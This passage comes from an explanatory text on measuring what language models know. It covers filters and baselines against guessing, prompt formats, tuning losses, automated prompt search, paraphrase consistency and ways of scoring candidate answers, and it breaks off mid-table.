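A tester can delete questions that are easy to guess, as Poerner and colleagues did, or keep them and subtract a baseline. Deleting them makes the remaining correct answers easier to interpret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used filters to test whether models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If a model still answered correctly when "the person" replaced the name, they dropped the question for that model. They also excluded questions whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. With all their precautions,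 the measured ability was about a third as high as without them. The document check would make little sense for a single fact, because a model normally learns one from text that mentions the subject and object together.

But filtering also deletes questions about facts that the model has stored. The question about Jean Marais disappears whether or not BERT has stored which language he spoke. Because the filter removes questions where the name suggests the right answer but keeps those where it suggests a wrong one, a model that uses both names and stored facts may do worse on the remaining questions than it would using stored facts alone. The questions to delete also differ from model to model. To compare models fairly, Yang and colleagues used only questions that none of the models could guess, so each added model leaves fewer questions.

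Subtracting the template's influence keeps every test question and can uncover facts that the template hides. Xu and colleagues subtract the final-layer activations for the prompt without its subject from those for the full prompt, then convert the result into a prediction. With handwritten templates, this raised the smaller BERT model's score on WIKI-UNI from 20.0% to 24.2% and Llama 2 7B's from 27.5% to 31.9%. On LAMA, their scores fell from 37.1% to 32.4% and from 51.9% to 48.4%, respectively. The researchers attribute these losses to the removal of lucky guesses, since most of the lost answers were ones the template favours. However, subtraction makes those answers less likely even when the model has stored the fact, so some of the lost answers may have reflected knowledge.

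The two methods can also be combined. When Xu and colleagues removed the questions whose answers the template favours most, subtraction began to raise scores on LAMA too, by up to 10.8 percentage points. They also applied subtraction to LAMA-UHN, a combination that reduces the influence of both names and templates. The smaller BERT model's score fell to 22.5%, from its original 37.1% on LAMA, while Llama 2 7B's fell to 43.5% from 51.9%. Guesses based on names and templates therefore seem to explain much less of Llama's success than of BERT's, although Llama may recognise names that the BERT-based filter left in.

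## How much does the prompt format change the result?

A tester can ask for the same fact in several formats, and each requires the model to do something besides recall the fact. Here are four ways to ask where Astrid Lindgren was born.

| Format | Example | What the model must also do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "Astrid Lindgren was born in the town of" | Continue the sentence with the fact and not with some other natural phrase |
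| Direct question | "In which town was Astrid Lindgren born?" | Treat the text as a question and answer it |
| Question with worked examples | The same question, after two or three answered questions about other writers | Follow the pattern of the examples |
| Request to report a likely word | "Here is the beginning of a sentence: Astrid Lindgren was born in the town of. What word is most likely to come next?" | Understand a question about a sentence and report a prediction |

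Worked examples help mainly by showing which kind of answer the tester wants. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B the words "Peter Grünberg was born in", and it continued with "Munich in 1939". When two sentences giving other people's birth years came first, it began with "1939", the correct year. It did so even when the years in the examples were wrong or the people were unknown to the model, so the examples set the form of the answer rather than supplying information.

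Adding examples to the prompt helps more on some tests than on others. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), ten examples raised a base model's completion score from under 50% to 72% on one benchmark, but by less than two percentage points on another.

### Base models and tuned models

Base models learn to continue text and chatbots learn to answer questions, so each might do best in its own format. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tested this with 100 questions about the areas of places such as lakes. They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question and counted the most frequent one as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct.

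| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | At least one correct answer, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% and 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% and 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% and 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% and 87% |

The format hardly mattered for the tuned models. Khalil and Mourad also tested four models that they had only in a tuned version, and in all eight cases the chat and completion scores were within five points of each other. The larger differences were between base and tuned versions of the same model. They call this loss the "instruction tax". It varied widely between models, so it seems to depend on how the developer tuned each one.

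The researchers conclude that the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, because the right answer was often missing from all of its samples. But an answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 54% chance of being absent from 12 samples. The results show that tuning made many right answers rarer, but not that it erased them. The scores are also slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's best prompt wording using the same 100 questions they scored it on.

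The loss was smaller for some facts than for others. Khalil and Mourad compared full systems built on the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, and gave the tuned model detailed instructions and worked examples. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong answers, the base model scored 0.82 for areas and the tuned model 0.62. For the countries that border a given country, the base model scored 0.96 and the tuned model 0.95. Many texts mention which countries share a border, so tuning may disturb these facts less.

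Wu and colleagues used a different method on 14 tuned models and also found that they almost always scored lower than their base versions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact. Further training changed how often models gave the memorised answer, but the direction of the change varied across model families. The phrasing of the question could also make a substantial difference.

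### Asking for a judgment

A tester can ask the model which word is likely or which sentence is better, instead of reading a probability directly. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two approaches in tests of linguistic knowledge in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They read the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", then measured it again after a prompt that quoted the same words and asked for the best next word. If prompting measured a model's predictions perfectly, the two probabilities would be equal.

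Their other tasks were to decide whether "arrow" or "interview" was more likely to end "The archer released the", and whether "Every child has studied" was better English than "Every child have studied". They worded the request for each task in three ways and tested six models, the newest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series.

Direct probabilities did as well as or better than prompting in nearly every case. The two methods agreed less as the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. Models judged grammar more accurately when they saw both sentences together than when they judged each one separately. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong judgment does not prove that a model lacks the underlying knowledge of language. Their prompts contained no worked examples, and they could not include OpenAI's chat models because the company did not provide their token probabilities.

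Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, followed this up by testing 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. The advantage that Hu and Levy found for direct probabilities held only for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Prompted judgments were more accurate for larger models.

Both methods were usually accurate on grammar, but their agreement was weak after accounting for chance. Two methods that are each right on 90% of sentence pairs would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

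Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage for grammar or for predicting words.

These experiments tested knowledge of language, and only part of the result carries over to facts. A model's judgment of a statement is still measured separately from its next-token probabilities, so a model that wrongly denies that Lindgren was born in Vimmerby may still rank "Vimmerby" first in a completion. But direct probability is a less suitable standard for facts than for language, because the probability of "Vimmerby" also depends on whether the text calls for a town or a year. Asking the model for the likeliest next word has the same problem, since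 it could correctly answer "1907" and still know the town.

### Broken sentences

Even within one format, the prompt may not be a proper sentence. mLAMA, which extends LAMA to 53 languages, combines templates and names that were translated separately. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) gives the example of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, a woman for whom the Russian template uses the masculine form of "was born". In Czech, the template for capital cities uses "kapitál", which means money or goods.

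Semenov and Sennrich filled in the English templates first, then translated the whole sentences with Google Translate. For the four Slavic languages, they also made a version with ChatGPT, which had to use Wikidata's translations of the names. They checked how often Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer above as many as 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Filled template | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
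| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |

The sets of facts differ between languages, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Google's translations raised the score in seven of the nine languages, but better grammar was only one reason. Google Translate sometimes added a clarification, such as that *The Pianist* is a film, and in Chinese it often kept or added the Latin spelling of a name. In Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little inflection, most of the gain came from better translations of the relation. The ChatGPT versions kept the names fixed, so they come closer to isolating the effect of a well-formed sentence.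 They raised the score by less than four points in Russian, Czech and Ukrainian, and lowered it by five in Croatian.

A broken template can also make it look as if a model has learned facts in only one direction. With the Czech templates, the model named the right capital for 52% of countries but the right country for 79% of capitals. With Google's translations, the figures were 89% and 83%.

English templates can be faulty too. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[S] is ___ citizen", but its answer key lists countries, so the answer counted as correct for the Norwegian politician Jens Evensen is "Norway". BERT answered "Danish", which is the wrong nationality but fits the grammar. Zhong and colleagues report that this template scored 0.0% across 966 facts, while "[S] is a citizen of ___" scored 41.5%.

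Completion also requires the answer to come last, which is awkward in languages such as Turkish and Japanese that normally put the verb at the end. A prompt could instead show a sentence with a gap and instruct the model to fill it, but Semenov and Sennrich avoid this because the result would depend on skills from later training as well as stored facts.

### Searching for a better prompt

Because a poor template can keep a model from producing a fact it knows, researchers have built programs that look for better ones. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the connecting words into templates. They made more templates by translating existing ones into German and back. They tested the templates on a separate set of facts and kept those that produced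 the most correct answers. This collection is called LPAQA.

For religion, "[S] who converted to ___" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's "[S] is affiliated with the ___ religion". The best single prompts added only three points to the smaller BERT model's overall score, but a weighted combination of many prompts raised it from 31.1% to 39.6%. A new wording can also give away part of the answer. For positions that people held, "[S] is elected ___" beat "[S] has the position of ___" by 7.9 points, but Wu and colleagues object that "elected" rules out jobs such as professor.

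*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt be readable. Its program puts five or seven placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank, then improves them one at a time. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers in a training set. It tests the most promising candidates and keeps the best, then moves on to another position. One resulting prompt for musical genre is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___", where Hall Overton is the subject. The program excludes proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training set, to keep prompts from giving away the answers.

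Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt removes the restriction to real tokens. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, before processing it. OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly while leaving the model itself unchanged. For *N* training facts with subjects *s* and objects *o*, it looks for vectors v₁ to vₘ that minimise:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

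The loss L falls as the right answers become more probable. OptiPrompt predicted a further 6.4% of LAMA facts compared with AutoPrompt.

### Did the prompt learn the answers?

The training facts could help a tuned prompt predict answers that the language model doesn't already contain, even though none of those facts appear in LAMA. Zhong and colleagues tested this by trying to predict LAMA's answers from the training facts alone. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. A simple statistical model that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

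OptiPrompt still scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of LAMA when used with a copy of BERT whose parameters were random, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT. Nearly all its successes with the random network came from giving the most common answer.

AutoPrompt's score of 0% with the random network doesn't show that its prompts are unbiased. With the real BERT, they produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. The prompt for positions held, which includes the words "explorers voting municipal", led BERT to answer "bishop" for every person. An ordinary rewording can also bias the answers. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

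Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the statistical model, or a BERT with some or all of its weights randomised, could predict it after training on the other facts, and counted the rest as hard.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

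AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts was 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of that advantage may come from patterns in the training data. OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by 6.3 points on hard facts, which suggests that it recovers more of what BERT has stored. The split between easy and hard facts is imperfect, however, because BERT may have stored many of the easy ones, and the hard ones may follow patterns that the three controls missed.

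Capital cities provide a further check because each answer is correct for only one subject, so knowing the most common answer barely helps. With no pattern in the answers to exploit, tuned prompts did worse than handwritten ones on *capital* and *capital of*. Handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, compared with 65.0% for LPAQA, 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 60.7% for the best version of OptiPrompt.

### Examples without a written prompt

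Wu and colleagues avoid the search for wording by leaving the relation out of the prompt altogether. They give the model a list of subjects and objects that share the relation, followed by the subject of the fact they want to test:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

To ask for Einstein's birth year, a tester might write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer the question from the pairs. The main tests used 50 pairs chosen at random from a separate set of facts. They compared the probability of the right answer with those of 99 other answers of the same type, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

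The examples have to convey both the question and the form of the answer, so their content matters more than in an ordinary prompt. Four correct pairs led Llama 2 7B to the right birth year for Grünberg, but one pair was not enough. Mistral 7B was also tested on a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years, with 40 entries altered. Replacing those entries with invented people had little effect on the others. Giving real laureates the wrong years sharply reduced the probabilities of the correct years in surrounding entries, perhaps because it was no longer clear that the list was about birth years.

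Across 12 relations and four models, when the models wrote freely, they gave the right answer 61% of the time with the method, 45% with human-written prompts and 32% with mined ones. When they instead chose among the 100 listed answers, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The method's lead over human-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7, so much of it came from showing the models what form of answer to give. In a test on one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, putting descriptive words between the subjects and objects improved the results little further, if at all.

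The same kind of list works for any relation and any model that can continue text, and Wu and colleagues used it to compare 49 models on 20,000 facts. It gives testers less influence over the result than a search over wordings does, but the model can still guess, because fifty pairs also show it which answers are common and the subject's name may suggest the answer. Running the same list with an invented name at the end would give a baseline for both effects.

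A correct answer also doesn't show which relation the model has recognised. Wu and colleagues point out that if a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has linked the pairs but hasn't shown that it knows the relation is called "capital". The model may not even be using that relation, since Paris, Madrid and Berlin are also their countries' largest cities. Adding "Turkey Ankara" would help distinguish the two relations, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul.

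## What do several wordings of one question show?

A tester who uses only one prompt per fact can't tell how much the model's answer depends on the wording. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Anne Redpath, a Scottish painter who died in Edinburgh. A model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with "Edinburgh", "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London" and "Anne Redpath expired at" with "Southampton".

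### Making and checking paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They started with LAMA's own templates and added those from LPAQA that were correct paraphrases. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote more templates. Two other experts corrected the collection and dropped any template they could not agree on. Finally, graduate students judged pairs of completed sentences, accepting 95.5% of the 156 supposed paraphrases and rejecting 98.3% of the 61 control pairs, which expressed different relations.

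Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, found ParaRel's templates too few and too alike, since "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]" count as two templates. For their dataset, MyriadLAMA, they wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 reword each one 19 times, and asked people to remove poor results. This gave them 4,100 templates. They also varied the subject's name, producing about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions, or about 260 per question. Their benchmark, BELIEF, uses these prompts to measure accuracy, consistency and overconfidence.

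Some newer studies use a language model to reword the questions. The instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require every paraphrase to be true under the same conditions as the original, add no new sub-question and keep the answer's name unchanged.

### Consistency without accuracy

Paraphrase consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings. For one fact and *n* wordings:

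consistency = number of pairs of wordings with the same answer ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Elazar and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. They used 31 relations for which each subject has only one right object, and let the models choose only among the objects that occur with the relation. The larger BERT model gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. Its accuracy with LAMA's original templates was 48.1%.

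A model can be consistent and wrong. BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for all three wordings that the researchers show. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation has a consistency of 100% and an accuracy of 23.1%. When BERT got a fact wrong in every wording, it still gave the same wrong answer to both wordings in nearly half of the pairs.

Training can make a model more consistent but less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT model to give similar probabilities for different wordings of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. When the training also included ordinary gap-filling, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the gap-filling, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

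Consistency can also understate what a model knows. Zhao and colleagues accept more than one answer to some questions, since John Lennon, for example, played both the guitar and the piano. When the prompt included four examples with the same template, Llama 3 8B was right 72.7% of the time but gave matching answers to only 40.2% of pairs. At that accuracy, both answers must be right in at least 0.727², or about 53%, of pairs, so in at least one pair in eight the model gave two right answers that did not match.

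### Any, all or most

A tester who asks for Lindgren's birthplace in four wordings has six pairs of wordings to compare, and four common scoring rules treat the answers very differently.

| Answers | Any right | All right | Mean | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vimmerby four times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vimmerby three times, Stockholm once | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Vimmerby, Stockholm, Gothenburg, Malmö | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
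| Stockholm four times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "any" rule rewards luck. If a guess is right a quarter of the time, independently for each wording, the probability that at least one of four guesses is right is:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

The "all" rule punishes small slips. If a model knows a fact and gives the right answer 90% of the time, the probability that it fails at least once in four wordings is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

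Under these assumptions, requiring three right answers out of four is a good compromise. It passes about 5% of guessed facts and fails about 5% of known ones. Another remedy is to judge each wording by the majority of several responses. Calderon and colleagues use up to eight. If every response has an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority is wrong for about 0.5% of questions, and a known fact fails their four-question test about 2% of the time, compared with 34% when each question gets one response.

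A model that guesses "Stockholm" once will probably do so again, so real guesses are not independent and the "any" rule is less lenient than the calculation suggests. The choice of rule still makes a large difference. The larger BERT model was right in at least one ParaRel wording for 65.7% of facts and in every wording for 29.5%. These shares also depend on the number of wordings, which ranges from 2 to 20 per relation, because more wordings make the "any" rule easier to satisfy and the "all" rule harder.

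MyriadLAMA takes the "any" rule to an extreme. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | Average over templates | Best template for each relation | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Four examples with the same template | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

The examples more than doubled the average but left the "any" score almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues use the "any" score to estimate the upper limit of what the model has stored. The large gap between the average and the best template shows how much a single poor template can miss. But with about 260 prompts per question, a model with an independent 2% chance of guessing right on each would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. The 87.6% may therefore include many facts that the model never stored.

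### Pooling wordings with KaRR

A tester who can read probabilities doesn't have to turn each wording into a right or wrong answer first. KaRR, the measure by Dong and colleagues that divides an object's probability by its baselines, pools the probabilities across wordings. For wordings *b* of the subject and relation, and names *g* of the object:

P(o | s, r) = Σ P(b | s, r) × Σ P(g | b) × P(o | g)

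The inner sum adds the probabilities of names such as "playwright" and "dramatist", weighting each by how likely the name is to refer to the right object, which reduces surface-form competition. The outer sum averages over wordings. Dong and colleagues collected 3,488 templates for 600 relations and about 1.4 million alternative names for entities.

KaRR's average over wordings can hide a failure on one of them, although the researchers describe KaRR as a test of whether a model knows a fact reliably. Alpaca 7B, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, gave Shakespeare's job as "playwright" when the prompt named William Shakespeare but as "boatman" when it used the nickname "Swan of Avon". Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60 with the usual name and 0.02 with the nickname. If both wordings have equal weight, the pooled probability is 0.31. If both baselines are 0.01, KaRR is 31, which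 is above the researchers' threshold of 22, so the fact counts as reliably known.

To test KaRR, volunteers wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts, and three other people rated GPT-2 XL's responses. KaRR's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with these ratings, compared with 0.22 for the "all" rule on ParaRel's templates and 0.17 for LAMA's single prompt. Averaging the answer's probability over several prompts had a correlation of 0.32, so averaging alone may account for about half of KaRR's advantage over the "all" rule. KaRR also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

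### Wording effects in recent models

Sampling alone can change a model's answer to the same question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates this randomness from the effect of wording. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 402 questions, each in seven wordings, five times per wording. The questions came from three benchmarks covering short factual questions, common misconceptions and school mathematics.

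In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. On the questions about misconceptions, for example, Qwen 3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings and 6.6% of comparisons within the same wording. Sampling therefore explains only part of the variation. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on the short factual questions, where it was right only about 1% of the time, so its correctness had little room to vary.

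Changes in individual answers between wordings can cancel out in a benchmark's total score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but answers to individual questions often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in some cases.

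Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, but only 20 of them are the same questions. Its accuracy is 30% both times, although its answers to 20 questions changed between right and wrong. It fails a third of the questions in the second wording that it got right in the first. Faghih and colleagues likewise found higher failure rates when they looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on the same kind of failure. Counting only those questions makes a model look worse than it is, because it includes lucky successes and leaves out questions the model got right only in the new wording.

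Models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. Some of these successes may be luck, because a model needs only one correct answer across all the paraphrases.

### Changing only the name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tests models with wordings of a question that differ only in the name used for its subject. Its benchmark, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It combines 14,672 facts with alternative names for their subjects, such as birth names, pseudonyms, abbreviations, spelling variants and common mistakes.

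Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes the model answered correctly only with the alternative name. It gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II.

Across 13 models, small changes in spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", had the least effect. Alternative names and abbreviations had the most effect, and common mistakes fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult, while long versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they often contain the familiar one. Larger models were usually more consistent, but none was perfectly so. A second question template produced similar results.

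The counts from a pilot study with Pythia 12B show what these changes look like. It compared 14,489 pairs of questions.

| | Right with the alternative name | Wrong with the alternative name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the article's title | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong with the article's title | 608 | 6,775 |

Nishida and colleagues call a pair of questions consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong, even if the two wrong answers differ. By that measure, 23.7% of pairs were inconsistent. But in most of the consistent pairs, both answers were wrong. The model got 7,106 questions right when they used the article's title, and it got 40% of those wrong when they used the other name.

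Some of these failures may not concern the fact being tested. To give Jack Back's occupation, a model must have stored something about that name or linked it to Guetta, and the link is a separate fact. When the researchers asked Pythia 12B whether two names refer to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was only 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. However, this did not explain why some kinds of name caused more failures than others. Initialisms caused more failures than long names in the main test, although the model recognised both about equally well.

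The study also suggests that models don't store a separate set of facts for each name. For ten models with public training data, the researchers counted how often that data mentions each subject, both in total and under the name used in the question. When the question used the article's title, the total count predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for the title's own count. For Pythia 12B, this partial correlation was 0.15, while the correlation for the title's count, controlling for the total, was −0.01. If the model stored facts separately for each name, mentions under other names should not help. The correlations are weak, though, and facts about widely mentioned people may also be easier to guess.

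### No difference in 104 tests

Calderon and colleagues report that phrasing is not a factor, which seems to contradict these results. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, words each question in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's text and one in everyday language. For example, one question asks for the band "formed by bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again", and the everyday version mentions "three guys from Friends Again". The researchers compared the two phrasings for 13 models, with and without reasoning before the answer, and for four types of question. None of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

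The tests compared the distributions of success under the two phrasings, with each question again judged by the majority of its responses. Equal distributions show that about as many facts succeed in one phrasing as in the other, but not necessarily the same facts. If 300 of WikiProfile's 2,150 facts succeeded only in the Wikipedia phrasing and another 300 only in the everyday one, the distributions would be identical even though the results differed for 28% of the facts. Ruling this out would require counting the facts whose results change between phrasings and comparing that count with the changes between two runs of the same phrasing.

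The result fits Faghih and colleagues' finding that overall accuracy changes little. Neither phrasing seems much harder than the other on average, but a model may still answer the two differently.

Scoring may explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from how answers were scored. Under rigid matching, a prompt that only changes how the model words its answer can seem to change what it knows. WikiProfile grades answers with a language model, which should reduce this problem. RedirectQA accepts any listed name for the right answer, so rigid matching is unlikely to explain all of the failures it found.

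### Are paraphrases ever equivalent?

A model that answers two wordings of a question differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning. Elazar and colleagues call their templates "quasi-paraphrases" because the wordings don't have to be strictly logically equivalent. For a car model, BERT answered "Nissan" after "is produced by" and "Renault" after "is created by". It was wrong about this car, but the two phrases can have different correct answers, since one company can design a car that another builds. A difference in meaning less easily explains BERT's answers about Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman. It completed "was born in" with "Amsterdam" and "is native to" with "Madagascar".

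The answer options can create false disagreements too. Hagström and colleagues point out that ParaRel's options for birthplace include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another counts as inconsistent, though both may be true. They found overlapping options in 12 of the 30 relations they examined. Both this overlap and awkward sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" affected the measured consistency. Even so, after they removed duplicate and conflicting facts from the data, the largest LLaMA model they tested, with 65 billion parameters, had a consistency of only 0.71.

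Two questions can also mean the same thing but differ in difficulty. "Where did Anne Redpath expire?" is harder for someone learning English than "Where did Anne Redpath die?", and a model may likewise have seen "die" far more often than "expire" in this context. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses automatic paraphrases that keep a question's meaning, and assumes that any change in performance comes from the model and not from a change in difficulty. ParaRel's annotators checked whether sentences were paraphrases but did not check whether they were equally difficult.

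Differences in meaning can't explain every changed answer, because models also change their answers when the wording barely changes. Elazar and colleagues looked separately at pairs of templates that have the same key words and the same grammatical link between subject and object, and differ only in details such as tense or word order. The larger BERT model gave different answers to the two templates in 21% of these pairs.

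Some wordings of a question may be harder than others, so failing one doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. A model that answers all of them correctly despite these differences is less likely to be relying on one convenient template. It may still be guessing from the subject's name, which stays the same across wordings, so the tester still needs a baseline, such as the same question about a made-up name.

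## What changes when the possible answers are restricted?

Rewording a question still leaves the model free to give any kind of answer. A tester can instead fix the possible answers in advance. There are three common ways to do this, shown here for the capital of Australia.

| Method | What the model receives | What the tester reads |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | "The capital of Australia is", followed by one candidate at a time | The probability of each candidate |
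| Lettered options | The question and a list: A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Perth, D. Melbourne | The most probable letter, or the letter in the written answer |
| True or false | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | "Yes" or "no" |

Candidate scoring, lettered options and true-or-false questions all settle which kind of answer counts. In candidate scoring, the list of candidates isn't in the prompt, but the tester compares only cities, so a natural continuation such as "a planned city" can't cause a failure. Lettered options show the model that the answer is a city. A true-or-false question proposes an answer, and the model only has to judge it.

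Restricting the possible answers also tests recognition instead of production, because the tester supplies the right answer. A model that can't name a novel when given its author may still pick the title out of a list. Guessing correctly also becomes easier. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with a true-or-false question.

Scores tend to rise when the possible answers are restricted, as they did when Wu and colleagues had models choose among 100 listed answers instead of writing freely. The higher scores may include facts that the models could recognise but not produce, as well as correct guesses made after ruling out most of the list.

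### Three ways to score a candidate

The simplest score for a candidate answer is its raw probability, P(a | q), which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.30 after "The capital of Australia is". Sydney scores higher, although Canberra is the correct answer. People write about Sydney far more often than about Canberra, so part of Sydney's probability may come from how often it is mentioned.

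Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by dividing by the answer's probability after a neutral context *c*, such as "The answer is":

PMI(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a | c)]

If Sydney has a probability of 0.02 after the neutral context and Canberra 0.001, the question makes Sydney 20 times as probable and Canberra 300 times as probable. PMI therefore picks Canberra.

Another correction deals with length, since each additional token usually lowers an answer's probability. Testers often average the log probabilities of an answer's *n* tokens, which ranks the candidates in the same order as:

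length-normalised score = P(a | q)^(1/n)

The next table adds two more Australian cities to the list.

| City | Tokens | Raw probability | Length-normalised score | Probability after neutral context | Ratio used in PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Canberra | 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 300 |
| Wollongong | 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Queanbeyan | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.000001 | 400 |

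Now a different wrong city ranks first under each score. Wollongong ranks first under length normalisation because the later tokens of its long name are nearly certain once the first has appeared, which raises the average. Queanbeyan, a small city next to Canberra that the model would name about once in 2,500 attempts, ranks first under PMI. It is so improbable after the neutral context that even a weak link to the question produces a large ratio. A tester could exclude candidates below some minimum raw probability, but would then have to choose the minimum.

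Results on real benchmarks don't establish which score to use. Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed a version of PMI with a neutral context suited to each task, compared all three scores on GPT-3. The results below are for its largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Length-normalised | PMI |
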